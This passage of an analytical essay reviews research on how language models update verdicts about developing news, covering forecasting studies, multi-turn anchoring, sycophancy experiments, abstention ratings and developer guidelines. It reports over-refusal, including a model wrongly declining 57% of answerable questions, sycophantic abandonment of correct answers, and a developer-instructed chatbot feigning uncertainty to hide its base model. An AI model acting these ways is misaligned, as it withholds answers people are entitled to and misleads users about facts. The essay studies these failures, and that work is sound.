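They didn't compare the model's revision with the final outcome because that, like a hindsight label, would reward a model for jumping from 60% to 100% after the police statement on the warehouse fire, even though the statement contained no evidence about the cause. Human forecasters are a better guide to how much a piece of news should change a forecast, but they can be wrong, and they may have reacted to something other than the article the search selected.

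The table shows how often a model's forecast and the human forecast both rose, both fell or both stayed the same. DeepSeek made the reasoning versions by training the ordinary models further.

| Model | Ordinary version, latest news | Reasoning version, latest news | Reasoning version, all news so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.0% | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama 8B | 22.0% | 33.6% | 30.1% |

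Picking one of the three directions at random would match the forecasters a third of the time, so the best models did about as well as chance. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The answer format explains some of the poor result, because models answered on a scale from 1 to 10 and couldn't report a shift of a few percentage points, while the scoring counted even small human shifts as movement.

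The models did better when the prompt only asked whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. With that prompt, the reasoning version of Llama 8B agreed with the forecasters 49% of the time and Qwen 7B 47%. But both strongly favoured "no change", so some of that agreement may come from pairs where the forecasters hadn't changed their forecasts.

The size of the models' changes also differed from that of the human changes, typically by about 15 or 16 percentage points for all six models. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models moved too little. The gap alone can't show this, because moving too much could produce the same gap. However, the models' forecasts were further from the human forecasts after the news than before it, which is what would happen if people changed their forecasts and the models mostly kept theirs.

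The comparison of sizes is rough because Yuan and colleagues convert human probabilities into confidence scores with a formula that never goes above 73%. If forecasters move from 60% to 90%, their score rises only from about 57% to 70%.

The two larger models agreed with the forecasters less often when they received every earlier news item as well as the latest one. Qwen 7B wrongly answered "up" on 278 pairs where the forecasters had not changed their forecast, compared with 221 when it saw only the latest item. Adding the human forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference.

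These models are all small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and now old, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots. The questions date from after October 2023, but the developers haven't disclosed when the models' training data end. If a model had already learned an outcome in training, the headline gave it no new information. The prompts told models to ignore anything they knew from after the stated date, but this instruction doesn't work reliably.

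### First answers tend to stick

Newer models also rarely changed their answers in a test where evidence arrived in stages. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same 50 cases of malicious activity online. Each case had 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, spread over four to six turns. After every turn, the model had to name one actor as responsible.

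In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same actor every time. It went from a wrong first answer to a right last one in only seven episodes, and from right to wrong in two.

Sticking to an answer was usually a mistake, because only about 20% of the final answers were right. The accuracy figures imply that in at least 242 of the 314 episodes without a change, the model gave the same wrong name from start to finish. Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes but never found the right actor.

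The models may have been unable to identify the actor, rather than stuck on their earlier answers. Giving them all the evidence in a single prompt would help to separate the two explanations. The first turn may also have held some of the best clues, since the evidence includes the actor's profile and motivation and arrived in its original order. Salimi and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning, or kept it to a minimum for Gemini, and ran each episode only once.

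The models also could not answer "not yet". They had to commit to an answer on the first turn, and their earlier answers stayed in the conversation. An experiment on ordinary tasks suggests that this does harm.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming and school mathematics into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the model has to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, and the user may not mention until the end that some melt. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Models filled in missing details with assumptions, offered complete solutions too early and then relied on them too heavily.

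The clearest evidence about early answers comes from a comparison on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one opening message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again in a last message | 76.6 | 66.5 |

When the user repeated everything in a last message, GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same information in a single opening message. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own early attempts.

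These models are also old, and the user had the missing details all along, so the experiment is closer to the mathematics problems with deleted sentences than to developing news. But it suggests that a chatbot that guesses "arson" on Monday may handle the laboratory report worse in the same conversation than in a new one. This would be easy to test directly. If it is true, saying that the question cannot yet be settled has a further advantage, because it leaves no wrong verdict in the conversation for the model to build on.

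### Asking afresh at each stage of a crisis

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked every question in a fresh prompt, so a model's earlier replies could not influence its later ones. They followed the start of the 2026 conflict in the Middle East through 11 decision points, from 27 February, just before American and Israeli strikes on Iran, to an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries on 6 March. The conflict began after the training cutoffs of the five models they used. At each point, the models received only news articles published by then. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the software dropped the oldest ones when the prompt became too long.

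The researchers asked 42 questions about specific developments, each at a single decision point, and five broad questions at all 11 points. The answers to the broad questions changed. Before the strikes, all the models expected a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. By the last date, they mostly expected a pause in the heaviest fighting within four to eight weeks, and a lasting settlement only after months or years.

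The models kept answering that the conflict probably wouldn't become a global war, but what they meant by this changed. At first they took a global war to mean direct fighting between major powers. Later they described a regional war that disrupted energy supplies and air travel around the world. A grader who compared only the verdicts would have missed this change.

Li and colleagues marked an event as not having happened if it hadn't occurred by the time they wrote the paper, at least a week after the question's date. They distinguish "not yet" from "no", and warn that a longer window could change some of these labels.

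On the 42 specific questions, the models' probabilities scored 0.72 on average. The score is 1 minus the average distance between forecast and outcome, so always answering 50% scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. The models did best on economic effects (0.79) and worse on political signals and the spread of the war to other countries (both 0.67). This scoring method favors exaggerated forecasts. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, answering 60% scores 0.52 on average, while answering 100% scores 0.60. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the scores, and they treat the numbers as secondary to their reading of the replies.

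Of these studies, this one is the closest to the warehouse case, because the evidence really did arrive over time. The models gave different answers when they had later news, but nobody checked whether each change was the right size. The models also never saw their previous answers, so they weren't revising them. If a user came back to the same conversation, the model would be able to see its earlier answer.

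### Confidence that drifts in a predictable direction

Testers can detect one kind of bad updating without knowing any of the right answers. As explained earlier, a model's confidence today should equal the average of the confidences it might have tomorrow. *Martingale Score* checks this with a regression. For many questions, testers record the model's first estimate $b$ and the change $\Delta b$ by the end of its reasoning, and fit a straight line:

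$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon$$

The score is the slope, $\beta_1$, and $\varepsilon$ is what the line leaves unexplained. A sound reasoner would have a slope of about zero. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise relative to low ones. With a slope of 0.04, a model that starts at 80% moves 2.4 points further upwards, on average, than one that starts at 20%.

The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which models reasoned step by step. The questions covered forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. In forecasting, set-ups with larger slopes had worse Brier scores. Telling models to think critically reduced the average slope only from 0.075 to 0.072.

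In these experiments, the models responded to their own reasoning, not to later evidence. A tester could apply the same regression to the confidence a model states at hour two and on day nine of each of 100 fires. A positive slope would suggest that the model treats new reports as support for whatever it already favoured. However, like the condition it is based on, the score would not detect a model that never changes its confidence.

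### Keeping a record outside the conversation

Software can also track the evidence so that the model doesn't have to infer it from a long conversation. *BeliefRAG* (Pu, 2026) describes a system that does this while searching a collection of documents. After each search, a language model rates how well the passages support an answer, whether they conflict and how much is missing. The system combines these ratings with a few other measurements to update six scores, for sufficiency, reliability, conflict, uncertainty, missing information and cost. It blends each new rating with the previous score so that a single odd rating has less effect.

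Fixed rules then decide what to do:

- If the passages conflict or look unreliable, the system removes the weak ones, rewrites the query and searches for replacements.
- If it estimates at least a 50% chance that the model would answer correctly, it answers.
- If not, it searches again, provided that another search has at least a 10% chance of making the question answerable.
- When further searching isn't worthwhile, it gives its best answer or abstains.

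On six sets of 100 questions, BeliefRAG scored 0.572 for overlap with the correct answers, slightly more than the 0.555 scored by a system that always ran a fixed schedule of searches, and used 39% fewer tokens. Replacing bad evidence mattered more than spotting it. On questions that needed several facts, accuracy was 68% with the full system and 63% when it removed weak passages without looking for new ones. When Pu supplied passages that supported a false answer, BeliefRAG followed them on 25% of questions, compared with 35–41% for other systems.

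The evidence in these tests already existed, and the system only had to find it. On the Monday of the warehouse fire, another search would have almost no chance of helping, so the system would stop and would not return to the question on day nine. A developer could add the date when the laboratory expects to report and have the system search again then. The rule for answering would also need to change, because it is based on an estimate of whether the model will be right, not whether the evidence is sufficient.

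*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a program that records its answers, along with the source of each and the model's confidence in it. When a user offers a correction, the program accepts it if its confidence in the old answer is below 75% or if a stored document supports the new one. It can say "I was wrong" only if the record contains a matching change. A similar system would let a chatbot answer day nine's question from scratch and still tell a returning reader what has changed since Monday.

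In a test with a very small model, the program accepted 44% of true corrections to answers it held and 15% of false ones. Several other checks that Cochinescu had set in advance failed. The rule also lets a user overwrite any answer held with low confidence, even if the stored documents contradict the user. This is a problem for news, because most answers should be held with low confidence early in a story.

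### Changing an answer because a user objects

A user who writes "I don't think that's right" about the warehouse gives the model a reason to check its answer but no evidence about the fire. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how the same four models reacted to pressure and to evidence. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right one. In a third version, the user presented the note's content as a personal opinion.

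| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a note | Corrected it after the same content as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones after reading evidence. Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. On one fact-checking dataset, this made Llama 3.1 give in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when shown real evidence. Training on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting evidence worked better. Llama 3.1 then improved at both tasks on three of the four datasets, though Qwen3 did so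 on only one.

Training a model to keep saying "not yet" when users press for a verdict might also make it keep saying "not yet" after the laboratory results arrive.

Recent commercial models have similar trouble. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a claim to multiple-choice questions and varied who made it. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the claim came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was much less likely than Sonnet 5 to give in to the user, but also much less likely to accept a correction from the trusted source.

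Half of the claims were right and corrected a mistake by the model, and half were wrong. Sonnet 5's 98% rate therefore means that it gave up at least 96% of its right answers when a trustworthy source contradicted them. Giving up a right answer can still be reasonable, because good sources are sometimes wrong and Shapira and colleagues judge a change by the support available at the time, on the same principle as a time-indexed label. The difference between the two rates may be more useful, because it measures how much more often a model changes its answer for a good source than for a user's bare opinion. It was 20 points for Sonnet 5 and only 6 for Opus 5.

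Instructions against deferring to users made the models follow users less often, but also made them follow good sources less often. The two effects correlated at 0.87 across the four commercial models. Models also followed users' false claims about as often when the prompt said that only an independent grader would see the reply. This suggests that they treat an objection as evidence and give it too much weight, and that sycophancy explains less of the problem than people often assume.

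Users' pressure on models may work best when news is still developing. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models almost always kept to well-established facts under pressure, but gave in more often as the user's claim became harder to check. In developing news, such claims are common. For example, almost no claim about a fire's cause is easy to check on the day it starts. The style of pressure hardly mattered in the study. Plain repetition succeeded 15% of the time, and emotional appeals and bad arguments worked slightly less well.

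A model's confidence doesn't fully predict which answers it will revise. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained a small program to classify statements as believed, disbelieved or neither, based on a model's internal activity. They treat "neither" as suspended belief. They then paired each believed statement with others that the model didn't disbelieve, in the form "Given [other statement], [believed statement]", and counted how often the model still believed the original statement.

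The model kept some beliefs in fewer of these pairings than others it had held with equal confidence. These fragile beliefs also changed more when a user challenged them repeatedly, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The statements were settled facts, such as where cities are, so it is not yet known whether the measure can identify fragile verdicts about the news.

### Scoring the warehouse fire

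A model that revises its answers can look just like one that never does if you test them on a single story. Suppose ten warehouse fires look the same at hour two, each with one unnamed witness. By day nine the laboratory has found that six were arson and four were accidents. One reader acts on the model's reply at hour two, and another acts on its reply on day nine. A right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "not yet" earns 0.

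| Model | Hour two | Day nine | Score if arson | Score if accident | All ten fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspends, then answers | "Not yet" | Right verdict | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 10 |
| Guesses, then corrects itself | "Arson" | Right verdict | 1 + 1 = 2 | −3 + 1 = −2 | 4 |
| Guesses and sticks | "Arson" | "Arson" | 1 + 1 = 2 | −3 − 3 = −6 | −12 |
| Suspends for ever | "Not yet" | "Not yet" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

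The two guessing models get the same score when the fire was arson. Their scores differ on the four accidents, because those are the only cases where the laboratory report contradicts the guess.

The model that corrects itself finishes 6 points behind the careful one, and it loses all 6 at hour two. If the penalty for a wrong verdict were 1 point instead of 3, the model that corrects itself would win by 12 points to 10. The model that suspends judgement forever finishes ahead of the one that sticks to its guesses. Even if a developer deducted a point each time the suspending model said "not yet" after the laboratory report, it would score −10, slightly better than the −12 of the model that sticks to its guesses.

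Two more turns would test whether a model changes its answer for bad reasons. The police statement on day two should not change the model's reply. On day ten, a user insists, without giving a reason, that the laboratory is wrong, and the model should keep its verdict. A model that gives in and switches to the wrong verdict loses 3 points with the next reader instead of earning 1. The model that sticks to its guesses would pass both turns, so a tester should read the results alongside the scores for the four accidents.

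## What do readers need from a suspended answer, and what does it cost them?

People who ask a chatbot a question usually want an answer, and they give lower ratings to replies that don't contain one. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 American adults replies to 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were true, and others were deliberately false replies that the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write.

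One group always got an answer. In the other four groups, the system sometimes replied, "I'm unable to answer that question." Two of these groups saw that reply twice and two saw it four times. In one group of each pair, the system also gave a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

| Reply | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 5 |
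|---|---|
| True answer | about 3.8 |
| False answer | about 3.0 |
| "Unable to answer", with a reason, twice in 18 | 1.91 |
| "Unable to answer", with a reason, four times in 18 | 1.41 |
| "Unable to answer", no reason, twice in 18 | 1.23 |
| "Unable to answer", no reason, four times in 18 | 1.24 |

The first two figures are estimates based on the differences Nahar and colleagues report between kinds of reply. Giving a reason helped when the system rarely failed to answer, but when it failed four times, the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

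Participants preferred false answers to no answer, even though they rated the false ones as less accurate than true ones. The average accuracy rating was about 3.1 out of 5 for false answers and about 3.9 for true ones, so many participants probably thought the false answers were right.

Nahar and colleagues also found that when a system sometimes held back, people rated its definite answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. The researchers take this as a sign that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment, but the system in this experiment wasn't discerning. The researchers had rotated the "unable" replies through the questions regardless of difficulty, so half the definite answers were false in every group. A chatbot that holds back only when it is unsure should make fewer mistakes in the answers it does give, but whether people would notice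 is still an open question.

Overall ratings of the system hardly differed between the five groups, so two or four annoying replies didn't noticeably lower people's opinion of it. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the always-answering system 0.41 points higher than the others, and they were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

### Which experiments tested a suspended answer?

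Nahar and colleagues call the replies in their study refusals, but "abstentions" is a better word, since the stated reason was a lack of evidence rather than a rule. The explanations never named the missing information or suggested asking again. Every question had a known answer, so the participants had nothing to wait for and good reason to be dissatisfied.

The earlier experiments they review are even less like studies of suspended answers. Wester and colleagues found that short, unexplained denials frustrated people more than informative ones. Zheng and colleagues found that an explanation made a refusal more acceptable, although people still preferred a system that did what they asked. Pasch found that users penalised refusals made on ethical grounds.

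Kim and colleagues (2024) tested hedged answers to medical questions. When a system opened with "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often, and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Suspended answers tend to use impersonal wording, because "that can't be settled yet" describes the evidence and not the chatbot. If the result carries over to suspended answers, some readers may overlook that opening, which is a reason to say exactly what is missing immediately afterward.

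If training on human feedback rewarded only satisfaction, these ratings would give even a false answer about 3.0 points and an explained "unable to answer" at most 1.91, so a model would do better to guess however unsure it was. Nahar and colleagues warn about this, though they didn't train a model on their ratings. Right-or-wrong grading at least gives no points for a wrong answer.

Companies respond to such feedback. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "directly reflects user feedback" and reduced unnecessary dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrasing. Cutting useless caveats improves a reply, but someone rating a reply about the warehouse on Monday can't know which caveats will turn out to matter. Developers could ask the same people to rate the same replies again on day nine, after the laboratory report. That would be slow, but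 it would show how much people dislike a suspended answer once they know what they would have lost with a definite one.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the current version of its document, dated 29 October 2026 and organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new text with the old and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice. He mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

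The edition of October 2025 shows in detail how such guidance applies to uncertain news. In it, OpenAI (2025) told its models to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does. One of the listed causes of uncertainty was information that had gone out of date because of a training cutoff or "rapidly changing circumstances". One example is close to a developing story. A user asks why Acme Company wants to buy XYZ Corporation, and neither company has given a reason. OpenAI compared three replies:

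- A flat statement of Acme's motive was a violation.
- "I'm not really sure, and it's hard to say", followed by the remark that it was all speculation, was also a violation.
- The approved reply set out what reports suggested, added other possible motives, and ended by noting that neither company had confirmed anything.

The approved reply is nearly a suspended answer, but it doesn't tell the user what would settle the matter, which is the last item on the checklist. It also mentions the lack of confirmation only at the end, as Meta AI did in NPR's test.

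Two other rules in that edition fit developing news less well. OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The warehouse fire turned out to be arson, so "Yes, it was arson" would rank first on Monday and the suspended answer third. OpenAI added that models should still express uncertainty, but the ranking itself works like a hindsight label. OpenAI also told models not to give percentages unless asked. "Probably" reads more naturally than "60%" but is less useful to an insurer.

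*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) also covers honesty about uncertainty. It asks Claude to be calibrated, to admit when it doesn't know something, and not to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. The last of these rules out the vague hedge about the warehouse, at least when it is meant to dodge the question. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, so neither company's rules are evidence of what its chatbot will do two hours into a fire.

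### Search notices and newsroom rules

Search engines and newsrooms had to deal with breaking news long before chatbots did. Since 2021, Google has placed a notice above some results warning that they seem to be changing quickly and that reliable sources can take time to publish. The notice suggests checking back later. Google's software shows it when a topic is moving fast and few sources have covered it, so nobody has to judge whether a particular claim is settled. The notice therefore doesn't tell readers what they are waiting for. It also leaves the results visible, including any rumours.

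Newsrooms are more specific. The BBC's editorial guidelines have long told journalists to be open about what they don't know and to avoid unfounded speculation. During big stories, many outlets publish one list of what they know and another of what they don't. Careful reporters also name whoever made a claim they haven't confirmed, so a reader can notice that five articles about the man at the loading dock all depend on one radio interview.

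In 2013, the American radio programme *On the Media* published a handbook to help audiences follow breaking news. It pointed out that "we are getting reports" could mean almost anything, whereas "we are seeking confirmation" means that the outlet has no confirmation.

A chatbot can copy most of what a newsroom does here, but a newsroom can also update its article, so a reader who returns days later finds the new version at the same address. A chatbot's reply stays unchanged in a private conversation, and the reader may already have sent a screenshot to friends. This is another reason to put a date on the reply.

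### Two replies about the warehouse

Suppose somebody who lives near the warehouse asks on Monday evening whether the fire was arson. Both of these replies withhold a verdict.

| Line | Less useful reply | More useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It's too early to draw firm conclusions." | "As of 6 pm on Monday, no investigator has given a cause." |
| 2 | "There are reports of suspicious activity." | "One unnamed witness told local radio that a man ran from the loading dock. He could have been fleeing the fire." |
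| 3 | "Investigations like this can be complex." | "A laboratory test of the debris could show whether someone used petrol." |
| 4 | "More details may emerge in the coming days." | "Petrol where the owners stored none would point to arson. A burnt-out fuse box where the fire began would point to an accident." |
| 5 | "Please rely on trusted sources." | "Whatever the cause, keep your windows shut while there is smoke. The fire service posts updates on its website." |

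A reader can see when the first line on the right has gone out of date, while "too early" on the left could stand for months. In line 2, "reports" suggests several sources, and "suspicious" is already an interpretation of what the man was doing. The version on the right states the same fact without the interpretation and mentions an innocent explanation.

Lines 3 and 4 on the left would be true of any fire, so no later event could show that the reply was out of date. The same lines on the right commit the chatbot in advance, so if the laboratory finds petrol and the chatbot still says "not yet" on day nine, anyone who kept Monday's reply can use it to show that the chatbot is wrong.

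The better reply is longer and takes more work, because the chatbot has to search for an official cause, trace the witness to the radio station, and know something about how investigators examine a fire. It can also get any of these details wrong, a risk that the reply on the left almost entirely avoids. The explanations that Nahar and colleagues tested were closer to the left-hand column. Nobody seems to have tested whether people prefer the right-hand one, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

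### Readers who can't wait

"Ask again once there is a laboratory report" is worse than useless to someone standing in the smoke. People in an emergency have to act before anybody knows the facts, and the earlier calculation of the harm from waiting assumed that the reader could safely wait.

Often, though, the chatbot can give advice without settling the question. Suppose the neighbour asks whether the smoke is poisonous, and nobody has tested the air. If shutting the windows counts as 1 point of harm and breathing poisonous smoke counts as 50, shutting them is worthwhile whenever the chance of poison is above 1 in 50, or 2%. Telling a newspaper that the owner has poisoned the town requires far stronger evidence. If the chance is 20%, the chatbot should advise the neighbour to shut the windows now and say that nobody knows yet what is in the smoke.

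In its October 2025 guidance, OpenAI asked for more explicit warnings about uncertainty when a mistake could do serious harm. That is sensible, but in an emergency delay may also do harm, so the advice should come before the explanation of what nobody knows. In the table above, line 5 would move to the top.

For some decisions, no easy precaution covers both possibilities. A police officer who has stopped a man near the loading dock has to hold him or let him go, and an insurer with a deadline has to pay or not. At most, a chatbot can give them a probability, the basis for it, and which of their options they could still reverse after the report. Advice can also imply a verdict that the chatbot never stated. Many people who read "leave the area immediately" will conclude that the smoke is poisonous, whatever the chatbot says next.

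### Settled questions presented as open

A chatbot that too readily calls questions unsettled does a different kind of harm. If it tells a parent that scientists can't yet say whether vaccines cause autism, it misinforms them about a question that large studies have answered, and its careful tone makes the mistake more persuasive.

Developers can measure how often a model declines to answer questions it should answer, and penalise this in training. They need to, because a low rate of false answers can hide the fault. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate of any model when it answered, but wrongly declined to answer 57% of the questions it should have answered. Abstain-R1 had a milder form of the same fault.

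An overall average can hide a high rate of false suspensions on one topic. A model could wrongly suspend judgment on 2% of all questions but on half of those about vaccines, if the topic makes it more cautious. Political names seemed to have that effect in one LiveFact example. Testers should therefore report false suspensions separately for sensitive subjects, where they do the most harm.

OpenAI's October 2025 rules prohibited false neutrality on questions with only one reasonable answer. In one example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the reply "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives" counts as a violation. Few models would need training to get such an easy case right. The difficult cases are questions that experts consider settled but much of the public does not.

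### Doubt as a tactic

Some people want a question to stay open. McGrath mentions a politician who suspends judgment on climate change, perhaps unconsciously, to avoid feeling pressure to act against donors' wishes. McGrath counts this as really suspending judgment, though the politician may be to blame for it. People can even put off judging a question until a cult leader gives the "okay", or until they feel like it.

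Industries have deliberately promoted doubt. In 1969, when the evidence that smoking causes cancer was already strong, an American tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." A chatbot trained on decades of such material could repeat that doubt without any intent to mislead.

The best defence is to require the reply to include the condition that would end the suspension. If the politician is waiting for a long record of rising temperatures, that record already exists. If he is waiting for every scientist to agree, anyone can see that his condition will never be met and so excuses him permanently. If a chatbot has to state its condition, readers can check it in the same way.

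A determined doubter can get round this by naming a reasonable condition and replacing it with a new one as soon as somebody meets it. Catching the switch requires a record of the earlier condition, which most chatbots don't keep from one user to the next.

The doubt can also come from whoever runs the chatbot. In another example from the October 2025 edition, a developer tells a chatbot called Fred to hide that it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks about this directly, Fred replies that it isn't sure. OpenAI marked this reply as correct because a developer may give such instructions, but warned that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies. A user can't tell a feigned "I'm not sure" from a sincere one by the wording. Fred's secret is minor, but a chemical company would have much more to gain from a customer-service bot that says it isn't sure whether the company's product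 is harmful. Requiring a condition would help a little here as well, because Fred would have to invent one.

### Sending people to worse sources

If the chatbot won't say whether the fire was arson, a reader may go to a site that will. The low satisfaction scores make this plausible, but Nahar and colleagues paid their participants to read all 18 replies, so they couldn't measure how many people would have left.

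Whether the worry justifies guessing depends on how many readers leave and where they go. Suppose 100 people ask about each fire, and a chatbot that guesses "arson" is wrong 40% of the time. If everyone believes what they read, the guess misleads an average of 40 people per fire. If the chatbot says "not yet" instead, and half of the readers go to a rumour site that is wrong 80% of the time, the site also misleads an average of 40. Guessing then misleads fewer people only if more than half of the readers leave for that site. If the site is wrong no more often than the chatbot's guess, suspending judgment can't mislead more people than guessing, even if everyone leaves.

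The chatbot's reply can also affect where people look next. If it reports what the witness said, explains why one witness isn't enough and links to the fire service, readers have less reason to look for a rumour and are better prepared for the one they are likely to find. A bare "I don't know" doesn't help with either. Some people will still prefer a site that names a culprit, probably no matter how the chatbot words its reply.

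### Who decides that a question is settled?

The replies to these objections share a weakness, because penalising false suspension requires somebody to label each question as settled or not. That is easy for the warehouse fire, since investigators are responsible for finding the cause and few people will dispute a laboratory report. Many of the most important questions have no such authority. In early 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that the covid pandemic more likely began with a laboratory accident, while other American intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural origin, so a model that follows "the official finding" would first have to choose which agency to follow.

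Governments can also have an interest in the answer. After Russia shelled the Ukrainian monastery, a statement from Moscow would not have settled the question. Scientific consensus is a better guide where it exists, but it takes time to form and can change.

Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. This protects users from a captured agency, but it leaves the decision with the model, and so in practice with the company that trained it, which may be answering the same question for millions of people. In its October 2025 text, OpenAI told models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. That is reasonable advice unless people disagree about which position has the strongest support.

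A chatbot can reduce the problem by saying who considers a question settled and on what grounds: "The fire investigators have concluded that it was arson, based on petrol in two places. The owner disputes this and has published no evidence." Readers can then disagree with the investigators without having to take the chatbot's word for anything. But the chatbot still decides how much space to give the owner's objection. Companies could publish the labels they train on for contested questions, with their reasons, and let outsiders challenge them. That would make the decisions visible, but someone at the company would still have to rule on the challenges.
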